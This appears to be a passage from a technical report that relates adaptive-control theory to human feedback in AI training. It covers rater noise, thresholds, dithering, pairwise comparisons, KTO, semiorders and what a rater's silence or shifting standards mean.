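In the second row of the table, a varied reference input kept the parameters bounded without a dead zone. Varied input helps because it can reveal parameter errors that have no effect under constant input. For example, the parameter that a car's cruise control uses to compensate for hills has no effect on a flat road, so it can be badly wrong without causing any error in speed. Parameter errors can also cancel each other. Errors of 3 and −3 contribute nothing as long as the signals they multiply are both 1, but if the second signal rises to 2, they contribute −3.

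Signals that vary enough to expose every such combination are persistently exciting, or "sufficiently rich". Formally, there must be a length of time T and a positive number α such that, over every interval of length T,

∫ (φᵀζ)² dt ≥ α‖φ‖²

for every possible parameter error φ. Any error in the parameters then shows up in the output within a time T, in proportion to its size, and the learning rule pushes back against it. A disturbance can still move the parameters away from their right values, but only by a limited amount. In the one-parameter example, the signal that multiplies the estimate is x itself, which fades as the drift goes on, so the evidence against the drifted estimate fades too.

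With a dead zone, the strength of the input matters as well as its variety. In an earlier example in the same report, Narendra and Peterson tested one controller with the reference inputs 16 cos 5t and 40 cos 5t. The stronger input left a smaller final parameter error, presumably because a larger input magnifies the effect of a wrong parameter until it exceeds the dead zone. In the simulation with the unstable plant, combining a varied input with the dead zone of 2 also reduced the output error.

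Narendra pointed out that in many practical cases engineers cannot guarantee that a plant's inputs are rich, which increases the need for dead zones. For example, an airline won't shake a full aircraft to help its autopilot learn. Even when the reference input is rich, it is hard to show that the signal reaching the plant is rich too. Annaswamy and Fradkov connect this with Alexander Feldbaum's 1960 idea of dual control, in which a controller should probe an uncertain system to learn about it but also act cautiously enough to keep it stable.

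### Other ways to stop the drift

A dead zone leaves some output error even when there is no disturbance. *Stable Model Reference Adaptive Control in the Presence of Bounded Disturbances* (Kreisselmeier and Narendra, 1981) avoids this by limiting the parameters instead. The controller learns from every error, however small, until the parameters leave a region that the engineer knows contains the right ones. An extra term in the learning rule then pulls them back. The output error can go to zero if the disturbance disappears, but the parameters may never settle while the disturbance persists.

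Sanei and French compared the two methods, using a slightly different form of parameter limit. They scored each method by the worst-case sum of the largest deviation, the largest control signal and the fastest change in control. The dead zone does better when the limit on the parameters is far too loose, because they can drift a long way before reaching it. Limiting the parameters does better when the engineer greatly overestimates the disturbance, because the dead zone is then so wide that the controller tolerates large errors. They proved this for systems with one unknown parameter and only outlined extensions to others.

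More recent work removes the need to know how large the disturbance is. In *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Global Practical IOS and Zero Asymptotic Gain*, Karafyllis and Krstic (2023) let the engineer choose how much error to accept. The controller pushes back increasingly hard until the error falls within that tolerance, then stops adapting. They prove that the error ends up within the tolerance for any bounded disturbance, however large, in a class of systems where the control can act directly against the disturbance. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (Karafyllis, Krstic and Aslanidis, 2024) extends the method to a broader class. The controller still has to measure the error, because that measurement determines when it stops adapting.

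### How far this carries over to human raters

None of these engineers was writing about human judgement, so applying their work to raters is an analogy, though part of it seems sound. If raters prefer one translation to another by 52 to 48, the difference may be due to chance, and a learner that ignores such narrow margins avoids learning from noise. A reward that stops rising once an answer is good enough may also restrain a language model. Quiet operation can hide faults in a translation system too. If users only give it weather reports, their approval is weak evidence of how well it handles "not suitable for children".

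The analogy is weaker for the bound. An engineer can test a sensor against a better one to measure how far its readings stray. A developer can show raters the same pair of translations twice, estimate how much their answers vary, and use that to judge roughly how wide the dead zone should be. But a rater who can't read the source language may approve the same mistranslation both times, so the test would find the rater very consistent and miss the blind spot.

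Varied inputs don't solve this either. They expose a wrong parameter in a controller because the parameter changes the measured output under some command, but an error in a rater's blind spot never changes the rater's answer. In the notation above, the entry of ζ for adequacy is always zero, so an error in adequacy adds nothing to ε, whatever text the system translates and whatever the size of the dead zone.

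## How much can be recovered from yes-or-no answers

Narendra and Peterson's controller measured its errors finely and ignored the small ones. A learner with a human rater often has the opposite problem, because it has to detect small improvements but receives only yes-or-no answers. It can detect many of them by averaging a large number of answers, but only if the answers vary. A rater who always applies exactly the same standard can therefore reveal less about small improvements than one whose standard varies.

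### Why some inconsistency helps

Suppose a rater approves a translation when its fluency q exceeds τ = 1, and the policy's current output scores 0. If a change to the policy raised q to 0.5, a perfectly consistent rater would still reject every translation. The approval rate would be zero before and after the change, so more ratings would not reveal the improvement. The learner gets no information about which changes lead toward approval until it happens to improve q by more than 1.

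Now let the rater waver. On each occasion the rater perceives q + e, where e is a fresh random error from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The rater approves when q + e exceeds τ, which happens with probability

P(approve) = Φ((q − τ)/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The probability of approval, P, rises smoothly with q, so even the smallest improvement makes approval slightly more likely. One answer gives almost no information about P, but the average of many answers approaches it.

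How many answers the learner needs depends on σ. Let p₀ and p₁ be the approval probabilities at q = 0 and q = 0.5. A common rough test for a real difference is that it should be at least two standard errors. With n ratings of each version, the expected difference reaches that size when

n = 4[p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

| σ | Approval at q = 0 | Approval at q = 0.5 | Ratings needed of each |
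|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | practically never | 0.00003% | about 14 million |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 173 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 34 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 62 |
| 2 | 30.9% | 40.1% | 211 |

A moderate amount of noise is best, and for these two versions σ = 0.5 is close to the optimum. With too little noise, the rater almost never approves either version, and with too much, the answers have little to do with quality. The figures at the top of the table are rougher because approvals are rare there. At σ = 0.25, the better version gets only about four in 173 ratings.

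Noise helps here because the threshold is in the wrong place. If the rater's threshold were at 0.25, between the two versions, a perfectly consistent rater would need one rating of each to separate them, while a rater with σ = 0.5 would need 12. *Signal Recovery From 1-Bit Quantized Noisy Samples via Adaptive Thresholding* (2018) found the same rise and fall in a one-bit sensor, whose output carried the most information about the signal at a moderate noise level. Moving the threshold is an alternative, but its best position depends on the signal being measured. Engineers and biologists call the benefit of noise stochastic resonance, which *What Is Stochastic Resonance?* broadly defines as any case where randomness has a positive role in signal processing.

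The noise has to be independent each time the rater answers. A rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it has given only one rating, however often the developer asks. The noise must also enter before the threshold is applied. If a rater rejects both versions every time but the website records 10% of clicks wrongly, both versions get a 10% approval rate and the developer can't detect the difference between them.

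The variation can come from the policy instead of the rater. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so some of its translations are better than its average. If their quality varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2.3% of them exceed the threshold of 1, even if the rater is perfectly consistent. Training can then make outputs like those more common.

### Dither

Engineers often add noise, called dither, before converting a fine signal into a coarse one. *Noise and Function* (2016) illustrates this with photographs in 256 shades of grey. A program turns every pixel at 128 or above white and every other pixel black, so a patch of shade 100 becomes solid black, just like a patch of shade 20. If the program first adds random noise spanning all 256 shades, about 39% of the pixels in the lighter patch turn white, compared with about 8% in the darker one. From a distance,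 the eye averages the black and white pixels into two different greys. The essay also describes a scheme by an engineer named Roberts for storing pictures with three bits per pixel instead of six, which kept the necessary detail by adding pseudo-random noise before rounding.

A picture has many neighbouring pixels to average, but a developer rarely gets 34 ratings of the same translation. *1-Bit Matrix Completion* (2012) shows that a learner can sometimes combine single answers about different items instead. The task is to estimate a large table of numbers, such as how much each viewer likes each film, from yes-or-no answers. In the simplest case, each entry is one number for the viewer multiplied by one number for the film, and the data show only whether the product is positive. Without noise, the problem has no unique solution even if the sign of every entry is known, because doubling one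 viewer's number changes none of the signs. If suitable random noise is added before the sign is taken, strong likes produce a "yes" more often than weak ones, and the problem becomes solvable. A reward model combines answers in a similar way when it learns from thousands of translations that were each judged once.

An engineer who adds dither also knows how much of it there is, and can therefore turn an approval rate back into a quantity:

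q = τ + σΦ⁻¹(P)

With τ = 1 and σ = 0.5, an approval rate of 15.9% gives q = 0.5. In the related problem of reconstructing a signal from the signs of many measurements, the signs contain no information about the signal's overall size unless dither is introduced, which *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on One-Bit Compressed Sensing of Approximately Sparse Signals* (2026) gives as the reason for introducing it. A developer usually knows neither τ nor σ for a human rater, but the approval rates still show which of two versions is better. The difference between their values of Φ⁻¹(P) gives the size of the improvement in units of σ.

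### A crowd of raters

A translation's quality, q, can also be recovered from the answers of many perfectly consistent raters if some are stricter than others. If their thresholds follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the share who approve the translation is the share whose thresholds lie below q, which is Φ((q − 1)/0.5). This is the same formula as for a single wavering rater with σ = 0.5. *One-bit Distributed Sensing and Coding for Field Estimation in Sensor Networks* makes the same point about sensors, that adding a random amount X to a reading and taking the sign is equivalent to comparing the reading with a random threshold, −X.

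If raters both waver and differ in strictness, the two variances add. In the example, 173 ratings of each version are needed when raters have σ = 0.25 and identical thresholds. If their thresholds also vary with a standard deviation of 0.43, the combined standard deviation is about 0.5 and 34 ratings of each version are enough, provided each rating comes from a different, randomly chosen rater.

Differences in strictness matter less when individual raters are noisy. *Point singularities and suprathreshold stochastic resonance in optimal coding* looked for the best thresholds for a group of noisy yes-or-no devices, a simple model of sensory neurons. In its numerical results for a normally distributed signal and noise, above a certain noise level it was best to set every device's threshold at the signal's average. Each device's independent noise was then enough to make the number of "yes" answers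 vary with the signal.

A developer can lose this information by taking a majority vote. With σ = 0.5, raters approve the two versions 2.3% and 15.9% of the time, but a panel of eleven that decides by majority would reject either version more than 99% of the time. The panel acts like one very consistent rater, which brings back the dead zone. To detect small improvements, the developer needs to keep the share of approvals.

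### What comparisons reveal

Comparisons avoid the problem of a badly placed threshold, but noise in the rater's judgments still determines how much a model can learn. A perfectly consistent rater who prefers A to B would give the same answer whether A were slightly or vastly better, so the answer doesn't show how much better A is.

In the Bradley–Terry model, raters choose less reliably as the gap between two translations' scores shrinks, so a developer can calculate the gap from the probability P that raters choose A over B. The gap is the logarithm of the odds, P/(1 − P). If raters prefer A to B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1. If they also prefer B to C 75% of the time, the gaps add and the odds multiply, so the model predicts that they will prefer A to C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If the developer finds that they choose A over C only 75% of the time, no set of scores,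 one per translation, fits all three results.

L. L. Thurstone's law of comparative judgement applies the same idea with normally distributed noise. If the rater perceives each option's quality with an independent error of standard deviation σ, the chance of choosing A over B is Φ((q(A) − q(B))/(σ√2)). As with approvals, the difference in quality is measured in units of the rater's noise.

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine only the differences between their reward scores. If a reward model added 5 to its score for every response to one prompt, every predicted choice would stay the same. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier result that such a shift doesn't change the best policy under the usual RLHF objective either. The shift has no effect there because the policy only chooses among responses to the same prompt.

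### How many comparisons a learner needs

If a rater picks the better of two options with probability 1/2 + δ, the two-standard-error test takes about 1/δ² comparisons. That is 100 comparisons for a 60–40 preference, 2,500 for 52–48 and 10,000 for 51–49. Under the Bradley–Terry model, δ is about a quarter of the score gap when the gap is small, so halving the gap quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

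Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, asked how fast a learner can improve many settings at once from such answers. One of their examples is fitting a hearing aid by repeatedly asking the patient "better or worse?". They treated the problem as minimising a loss f that is shaped like a bowl, with at least some upward curvature in every direction. They assumed that the rater identifies the better of two settings x and y with probability at least

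1/2 + min{δ₀, μ|f(x) − f(y)|^(κ−1)}

The exponent κ describes how quickly accuracy falls to chance as the options become more alike. If κ = 1, accuracy stays above a fixed level greater than 50% even for nearly identical options, and the remaining loss can shrink exponentially with the number of comparisons T. If κ = 2, as with Thurstone's normal noise, the loss can shrink no faster than 1/√T, so making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many comparisons. If κ = 3, it takes 10,000 times as many. A high κ resembles a dead zone, except that small differences can still be detected with a very large number of comparisons.

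The algorithm picks one setting at random, uses comparisons to narrow in on its best value, and then picks another. It repeats each comparison until it is confident of the answer. Near the best value, two points can be equally good and no amount of repetition will separate them, so the algorithm tries more points along the line. If two of three equally spaced points are equally good, the curvature of the bowl guarantees that the third is measurably different.

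Jamieson and colleagues also proved that a learner cannot beat the 1/√T rate even if it receives a noisy numerical score at every step. Replacing the scores with better-or-worse answers therefore does not worsen the rate, although their algorithm's guarantee worsens faster than the theoretical limit as the number of settings grows. When scores are already noisy, the noise limits learning more than the coarseness of the answers does.

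The guarantees get weaker without the bowl shape. *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2022) covers a wide range of relationships between the difference in quality and the rater's choice. For smooth S-shaped relationships like the Bradley–Terry curve, its algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² comparisons to get within ε of the best loss in a bowl-shaped problem, the same dependence on ε as Jamieson and colleagues found. If the bowl can be flat in places, the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of four.

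At the other extreme, where every answer is correct, comparisons still show only which way is downhill, not how steep the slope is, because doubling every difference in loss would leave the answers unchanged. Standard fast optimisation methods need the steepness to decide how far to move. Richtárik and Mahran (2026), in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, give a fast method that doesn't need it. Their method estimates the downhill direction, uses comparisons to find roughly the lowest point along it, and then searches a plane that contains the starting point, the new point and the running sum of all the directions so far.

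To bring the loss within 1/A of a fixed starting scale in a problem with d settings, the method needs about d√A comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Earlier comparison methods needed about dA or d². With 1,000 settings and A = 10,000, that is roughly 100,000 comparisons instead of 10 million or 1 million. A method that measures the loss exactly would also need about d√A measurements, and over a wide range of A no method can do substantially better, so a correct yes-or-no answer is nearly as useful as an exact value. Richtárik and Mahran use majority votes to extend the result to unreliable answers, but only if each answer is correct with a fixed probability above one half, which isn't the case when a human chooses between two nearly identical translations.

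*Sign-SZPO* (2025) provides theory closer to RLHF. It analyses a learner that alters its policy slightly, asks raters which version they prefer, and takes a majority vote. The alteration can't be arbitrarily small, as it can in ordinary optimisation, because raters may not be able to tell the two versions apart. But a larger alteration gives a less precise estimate of the slope. Suppose quality falls with the square of the distance from the best setting, and the current setting is 0.1 too high. Versions 0.1 either side of the current one differ in quality by 0.04, while versions 1 either side differ by 0.4, which a rater is much more likely to notice. If quality fell faster on one side of the peak than the other, however, comparing the widely spaced versions could lead the learner in the wrong direction.

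*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a learner that needs about as many trial runs as one with explicit numerical rewards, on the order of 1/ε⁶ to reach an error of ε. But each run also needs on the order of 1/ε² human evaluators, for a total on the order of 1/ε⁸ answers. Halving the error therefore takes 64 times as many runs and 256 times as many answers.

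These bounds show how the number of labels needed grows, but they don't predict how many a chatbot needs. Most assume a convex problem, and training a language model is not a convex problem. They also assume the learner can choose every question, whereas many preference datasets are collected in advance.

### Training a language model on single approvals

Chatbot users often press thumbs up or down without seeing a second answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) to train a policy directly on such labels, without paired answers or a reward model. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and become less sensitive to further changes as outcomes move away from that point.

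For a response y to a prompt x, KTO first measures how much more likely training has made that response:

r = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π is the policy in training and π_ref is the model it started from. Let s(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The value of a response is then

v = λ_D s(β(r − z₀)) if the user approved it

v = λ_U s(β(z₀ − r)) if the user rejected it

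and the loss is the average of λ_D − v over approved responses and λ_U − v over rejected ones. The weights λ_D and λ_U are both 1 by default, which leaves out prospect theory's best-known claim, that losses count for more than gains. Developers can change them when one kind of label is much more common than the other.

The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the policy's own responses, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting model. If the policy raises the probability of an approved response through a crude change to its general behaviour, z₀ rises too and the loss does not improve, so the policy has to learn what distinguishes the approved responses. Computing z₀ exactly would be slow, so KTO estimates it by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch.

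An example has the most influence on training when r = z₀, and the constant β, often 0.1, determines how quickly that influence falls as r moves away from z₀. With β = 0.1 and z₀ = 0, the influence is 79% of its maximum at r = 10 and less than 3% at r = 50 or r = −50. KTO therefore nearly ignores approved responses that the policy has already learned. Whereas the dead zones of adaptive control discarded the smallest errors, KTO also nearly ignores some of the largest, namely approved responses to which the policy now assigns extremely low probability. Some of these may be mistaken clicks, which are useful to ignore, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that others may be difficult examples the policy needs to learn from.

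In experiments on models with between 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, which trains directly on pairs of responses. In one comparison, replacing DPO with KTO raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 40.0 to 53.5. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, DPO scored 58.2 and KTO scored 58.6. When KTO saw only one response from each pair, which halved the data, it still scored 50.0 on GSM8K.

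The KTO results are weaker evidence for thumbs-up data than they seem, because Ethayarajh and colleagues made their labels by splitting preference pairs, labeling the preferred response desirable and the other undesirable. Even when KTO was trained on only one response per prompt, that response's label came from a comparison with the one they had removed. A user judging each response against a fixed standard would often have approved both or rejected both.

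*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) avoids this problem because its labels are absolute, with each program either passing or failing its tests. DPO trained on pairs of one passing and one failing program, and KTO trained on individual programs from the same pool. Their results differed by at most 0.012 on each of seven scores, and KTO was ahead on five. KTO could also use programs from tasks where all attempts passed or all failed, while DPO could not because those tasks provide no pairs. Automatic tests supplied the labels, so the result doesn't account for the inconsistency of human users.

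There is also a mathematical reason why single labels can replace pairs. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes binary classifier optimisation, which treats R = βr as a score and trains the policy to give approved responses a high score and rejected ones a low score. For an approved response A and a rejected response B, the sum of the two separate losses is always greater than the DPO loss for the pair:

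−log s(R(A)) − log s(−R(B)) > −log s(R(A) − R(B))

To see why, let a = R(A) and b = −R(B). The left side is the logarithm of (1 + e⁻ᵃ)(1 + e⁻ᵇ), which expands to 1 + e⁻ᵃ + e⁻ᵇ + e⁻ᵃe⁻ᵇ. The right side is the logarithm of 1 + e⁻ᵃe⁻ᵇ, which is smaller. Reducing the sum of the separate losses to a given level therefore guarantees that the pairwise loss is below that level, even though training never uses pairs.

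Unlike KTO, this method keeps learning from approved responses to which the policy assigns very low probability. Whether this helps probably depends on how many labels are wrong. When Ethayarajh and colleagues made a similar change to KTO, its GSM8K score fell by 11 points. They recommend KTO for labels that are already binary and for preference pairs that are noisy or contradict one another. They expect DPO to work better when the pairs are clean and consistent.

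### What no number of answers can recover

Averaging works because the probability of approval depends on quality. If a rater judges fluency f but cannot judge adequacy a, the probability is Φ((f − τ)/σ), and a does not appear in it. Consider two hypotheses about a batch of fluent translations: they are all accurate, or they all reverse the meaning. Every possible series of answers is equally likely under both hypotheses, so

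P(answers | accurate) / P(answers | reversed) = 1

By Bayes' rule, a learner that initially assigns equal probability to the two hypotheses will still do so after any number of ratings. Other information, such as what it learned about both languages before the ratings began, may favor one hypothesis, but the ratings add no evidence for either. More noise changes σ and a more varied crowd changes the spread of τ, but neither makes the formula depend on a. Asking raters to compare translations doesn't help either, because they would split evenly between two that are equally fluent.

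Even a very weak dependence of approval on accuracy can be detected with enough ratings. If raters approve 51% of accurate translations and 50% of inaccurate ones, about 20,000 ratings of each type of translation are enough for the two-standard-error test.

A crowd's approval rate can depend on accuracy even if most raters can't judge it, as long as some can. Suppose 98% of raters can't read the source and approve 90% of fluent translations, accurate or not. The other 2% can read it, and they approve accurate translations at the same rate but reject every mistranslation. Approval is then 90% for accurate translations and 88.2% for mistranslations, a difference that takes about 2,400 ratings of each kind to detect. A reward model that reads both the source and the translation could in principle learn from this difference. Majority voting would almost erase it, since a panel of eleven drawn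 from this crowd would approve either kind more than 99.9% of the time. If nobody in the crowd can read the source, the approval rate is 90% for both kinds, and adding raters makes the estimate of that rate more precise without helping to distinguish accurate translations from mistranslations.

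## Where human trainers' thresholds lie, and what their silence means

To use people's ratings well, a developer needs to know how large a change must be for raters to notice it, and what raters mean when they don't respond. Both vary. The threshold for noticing a change differs greatly between people, and the same person may judge the same action differently depending on what the learner did just before.

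### Small changes that add up

Suppose someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five, and is offered 401 cups that run from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the last. They won't care which of two neighbouring cups they get, but will care whether they get the first or the last. Suzuki (2010) quotes this example from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*. It contradicts the usual theory of preference, which assumes that if A is as good as B, and B is as good as C, then A is as good as C.

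Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped that assumption. In the simplest version of his theory, a person prefers x to y only if

u(x) > u(y) + δ

where u is the value that the person places on each option and δ is the just noticeable difference, treated here as a sharp limit. Preferences that follow this rule form a semiorder. Luce also allowed the threshold to change with the starting value.

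Suppose a rater cannot notice differences in fluency smaller than 0.25 points, and each update to a policy lowers the fluency of its translations by 0.2. If the rater compares each version only with the previous one, they will report "no difference" every time, even as ten updates lower the score from 9 to 7. Further updates can keep lowering it without the rater noticing. If the rater instead compares each version with the original, they will object after the second update, when the loss reaches 0.4.

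The losses are easier to catch if the rater's threshold is less rigid. *Double Threshold Digraphs* (2017) uses two thresholds to model the well-known finding that people sometimes notice differences too small for them to notice reliably. If a rater detects a difference of 0.25 in 75% of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the rater will prefer the older version about 71% of the time after a loss of 0.2. About 23 comparisons would then be enough for the two-standard-error test.

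*Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) shows that thresholds on several qualities at once can make preferences run in a circle, so that a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. For the same reason, a rater can approve a series of edits that together make a text worse in every respect.

Suppose a rater gives equal weight to fluency, tone and layout but ignores any change smaller than 1 point. The first edit raises fluency by 1.2 and lowers tone and layout by 0.9 each. The rater notices only the gain and approves, although the total has fallen by 0.6. The second edit raises tone by 1.2 and lowers the other two by 0.9 each, and the third does the same for layout. Each quality has now risen by 1.2 once and fallen by 0.9 twice, so all three are 0.6 lower than at the start. Thirty such edits would lower each quality by 6 points, and the rater would approve every one. If the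 rater compared each version with the original instead of the previous version, they would notice the problem at the second edit, when layout is down by 1.8.

### A measured threshold

Medrano, Thomas and Rouse (2022), in *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?*, measured the threshold for noticing a change in physical effort. Ten young adults walked on a treadmill wearing motorised ankle exoskeletons, which help the foot push off the ground. The assistance changed every two minutes, and the walkers gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to say whether they were working harder than before. The researchers also estimated the walkers' energy use from their breathing.

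Energy use had to change by an average of 22.7% before the walkers could detect the change 75% of the time, though individual thresholds ranged from 6.4% to 69.9%. Exoskeletons built over the previous decade had reduced the energy needed for walking by an average of 9.6%. The average wearer would detect a change of that size about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A designer relying only on wearers' judgments would therefore need about 83 comparisons, or nearly three hours of walking, to show that such a device helps an average wearer. But three of the ten participants had thresholds below 9.6%, so they would probably notice the benefit.

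The estimates are rough. Medrano and colleagues collected about 100 comparisons per person, while psychophysicists recommend about 300. Their analysis also capped thresholds at 70%, so the highest estimate, which is at the cap, may be too low. Changing the cap has less effect on the average, which would have been 21.9% with a cap of 60% and 23.2% with a cap of 80%.

Earlier studies found that people settle into more efficient ways of walking even when they save only about 5% of their energy. Medrano and colleagues suggest that the body may respond to differences that people can't consciously report. If so, a thumbs up or down leaves out some of what the walker's movements reveal. The same may be true of readers who slow down at a clumsy phrase and then approve it, but the 22.7% figure applies only to exertion, not to text.

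### Teachers who correct only large errors

In *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021) tested how a teacher's threshold affects the learner. They used programs as teachers so that they could set the threshold. A small simulated car followed fixed routes through simulated homes, repeatedly choosing among 64 paths, each a metre long. The teacher gave each path a hidden penalty based on factors such as its distance from stairs and chairs. It corrected the car only when the chosen path's penalty exceeded the best path's by more than the threshold.

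Schmittle and colleagues tried thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, with ten trials each, in a home where the teacher wanted the car to avoid stairs and chairs. Lower thresholds led to lower final costs but required more corrections. As the threshold rose, the car stopped avoiding the stairs and chairs and just followed its route. They suggest that a human teacher should aim for a threshold of about 0.25 to 0.5, which would teach the desired behaviour without too many corrections.

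A threshold that is harmless in one task can be harmful in another. With a threshold of 1.0, a car learning to avoid doors in one home brought its excess cost close to zero within 5,000 steps. In two other homes, where the teacher cared about stairs, the corrections tailed off while the car's choices were still adding excess cost. The car kept making errors that were each too small to trigger a correction.

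These results show how a threshold affects a learner, but they don't show where human thresholds lie. Schmittle and colleagues point out that a human teacher's threshold is unknown and varies from task to task.

### What silence means

The car stopped improving because the algorithm took a missing correction to mean that the action was "good enough" and left the policy unchanged. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) introduced COACH, a training method that also leaves the policy unchanged when the trainer gives no feedback.

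This is a cautious way to treat silence. If the trainer was looking at a phone, the learner misses a lesson but doesn't learn anything false. Counting silence as approval would be riskier. Suppose 20 out of every 100 outputs are bad, and the rater objects to every bad output they look at but never to a good one. If the rater looks at everything, silence means the output is good. If the rater looks at only 60% of outputs, silence follows all 80 good outputs and 8 bad ones, so about 9% of the "approvals" are wrong. If the rater looks at only 10%, about 18% are wrong, which is hardly better than assuming every output is good.

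*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) simulated inattentive trainers in two simple games, a maze game and a taxi-driving game. The trainer was supposed to respond with +1 when the player moved closer to its goal and −1 when it did not, but it sometimes gave no response, responded a step or two late, or left for good after 30 rounds.

In the maze, less frequent feedback slowed learning and lowered scores for every method tested. It especially hurt Deep TAMER, which learns only from the trainer. Deep TAMER also stopped improving once the trainer left, while the researchers' own method kept improving because it also learned from the game's rewards. Adding the trainer's responses to the game's rewards helped when the responses were immediate but not when they were delayed, presumably because the learner credited them to the wrong moves.

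The missing responses in these games were random, so every kind of mistake eventually got a response, and a learner could make up for the gaps with more training. Schmittle and colleagues' teacher was silent about the same small errors every time, so more driving did not help. In both cases, the developer sees only that the trainer has stopped responding. A falling number of corrections could mean that the policy has improved, that its remaining errors are below the threshold, or that the trainer is tired.

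Some of this ambiguity goes away if trainers can say why they aren't giving a verdict. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) describes a system for training game-playing programs in which a person can label an action good, bad or "cannot tell", or skip the rest of a recorded game. The system doesn't train on "cannot tell" or skipped material, so it doesn't treat uncertainty as approval.

### Judging the learner against its own past

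Trainers also give less feedback when a learner does well. Several studies had found that people give less feedback as training proceeds, perhaps because they tire or because their expectations change. To separate these explanations, MacGlashan and colleagues asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without walking through green ones. They told participants that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and the dog behaved that way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog avoided the green squares but took a longer route than necessary.

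Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. These were their ratings of the first step of the third round:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the same step after bad behaviour and punish it after alright or good behaviour. Fatigue can't explain this, because everyone had rated the same number of rounds.

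MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people's feedback resembles what reinforcement-learning researchers call the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the long-term value of taking action a in situation s minus the value of what the learner would usually do there. Suppose three actions are worth 2, 5 and 8. If the learner nearly always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of 3 and deserves praise. Once the learner nearly always takes the best one, the middle action's advantage falls to −3 and it deserves criticism. The best action then has an advantage of zero, so a trainer who followed the formula exactly would give no feedback when the learner chose it.

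The experiment supports the general idea better than the formula. A dog that was alright before and is alright now has an advantage of about zero, but participants gave it the lowest average rating of the three dogs. They may have been punishing it for repeating a mistake. The difference between the dogs whose earlier behaviour was alright and good was not statistically significant, so the experiment shows only that earlier bad behaviour made people more generous.

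Developers who combine ratings from different stages of training may be mixing different standards. An early model may get a thumbs up because its answer was better than usual, while a later model may get a thumbs down for an equally good answer. An algorithm that treats praise as a fixed reward can also unlearn an action once the trainer stops praising it. MacGlashan and colleagues report seeing this in a robot experiment with TAMER, the method on which Deep TAMER is based. COACH avoids the problem by treating feedback as a comment on the current policy, so a lack of praise leaves the policy unchanged.

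A shifting standard could also hide gradual decline. If people judge a system against its recent behaviour, ten successive losses of 0.2 could pass without complaint. The dog experiment did not test this, because the only dog that got worse did so in a single large step.

### Thumbs up or a score out of ten

If a rater's answers depend on mood and expectation, a finer scale might record more noise instead of more information. *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 90 online workers who watched short clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half rated each movement good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The workers watched 200 clips without being told that the second hundred repeated the first.

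Workers with two buttons gave the same answer both times for 76.3% of the clips. Those with the 0–10 scale gave exactly the same score only 25.2% of the time, but their two scores were within one point for 58.2% of clips and within two points for 77.7%. Even with a two-point allowance, agreeing by chance is harder on the scale than with two buttons, since someone answering at random would agree with themselves about 40% of the time on the scale and half the time with the buttons.

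Even on this simple task, the two-button workers contradicted themselves on nearly a quarter of the clips. If slips were independent and equally likely on every answer, about 14% of answers would be slips. But some of the inconsistency was not random. Of the 90 workers, 74 changed their average rating by more than about 10% between the two halves, and 48 of these became more generous. After correction for the number of tests, the change in ratings was significant for 15 of the 45 workers with buttons and 27 of the 45 with the scale.

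Yu and colleagues also compared the ratings with three measures of how good each movement was, calculated from a fully trained robot, and found no significant difference between the scale and the buttons on any of them. Scoring took about as long with the scale (29 minutes 56 seconds on average) as with the buttons (29 minutes 22 seconds).

They then trained a separate model on each worker's ratings and tested each model ten times on the real robot. Models trained on the raw 0–10 scores, with 5 subtracted so that low scores counted as negative, did slightly worse than those trained on the two buttons. The researchers also processed the scores with a method called STEADY, which accounts for how each worker uses the scale. It divides a worker's scores into a favourable and an unfavourable group, then gives more weight to scores that clearly belong to their group. A 6 might therefore count as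 criticism from a generous worker and praise from a harsh one. With STEADY, the models averaged 4.22 points better than with the two buttons, on a scale from −50 to 14.

A finer scale helped only after the researchers had worked out what each person's scores meant. It may help less in tasks where people struggle to tell good from bad.

### "No difference" as an answer

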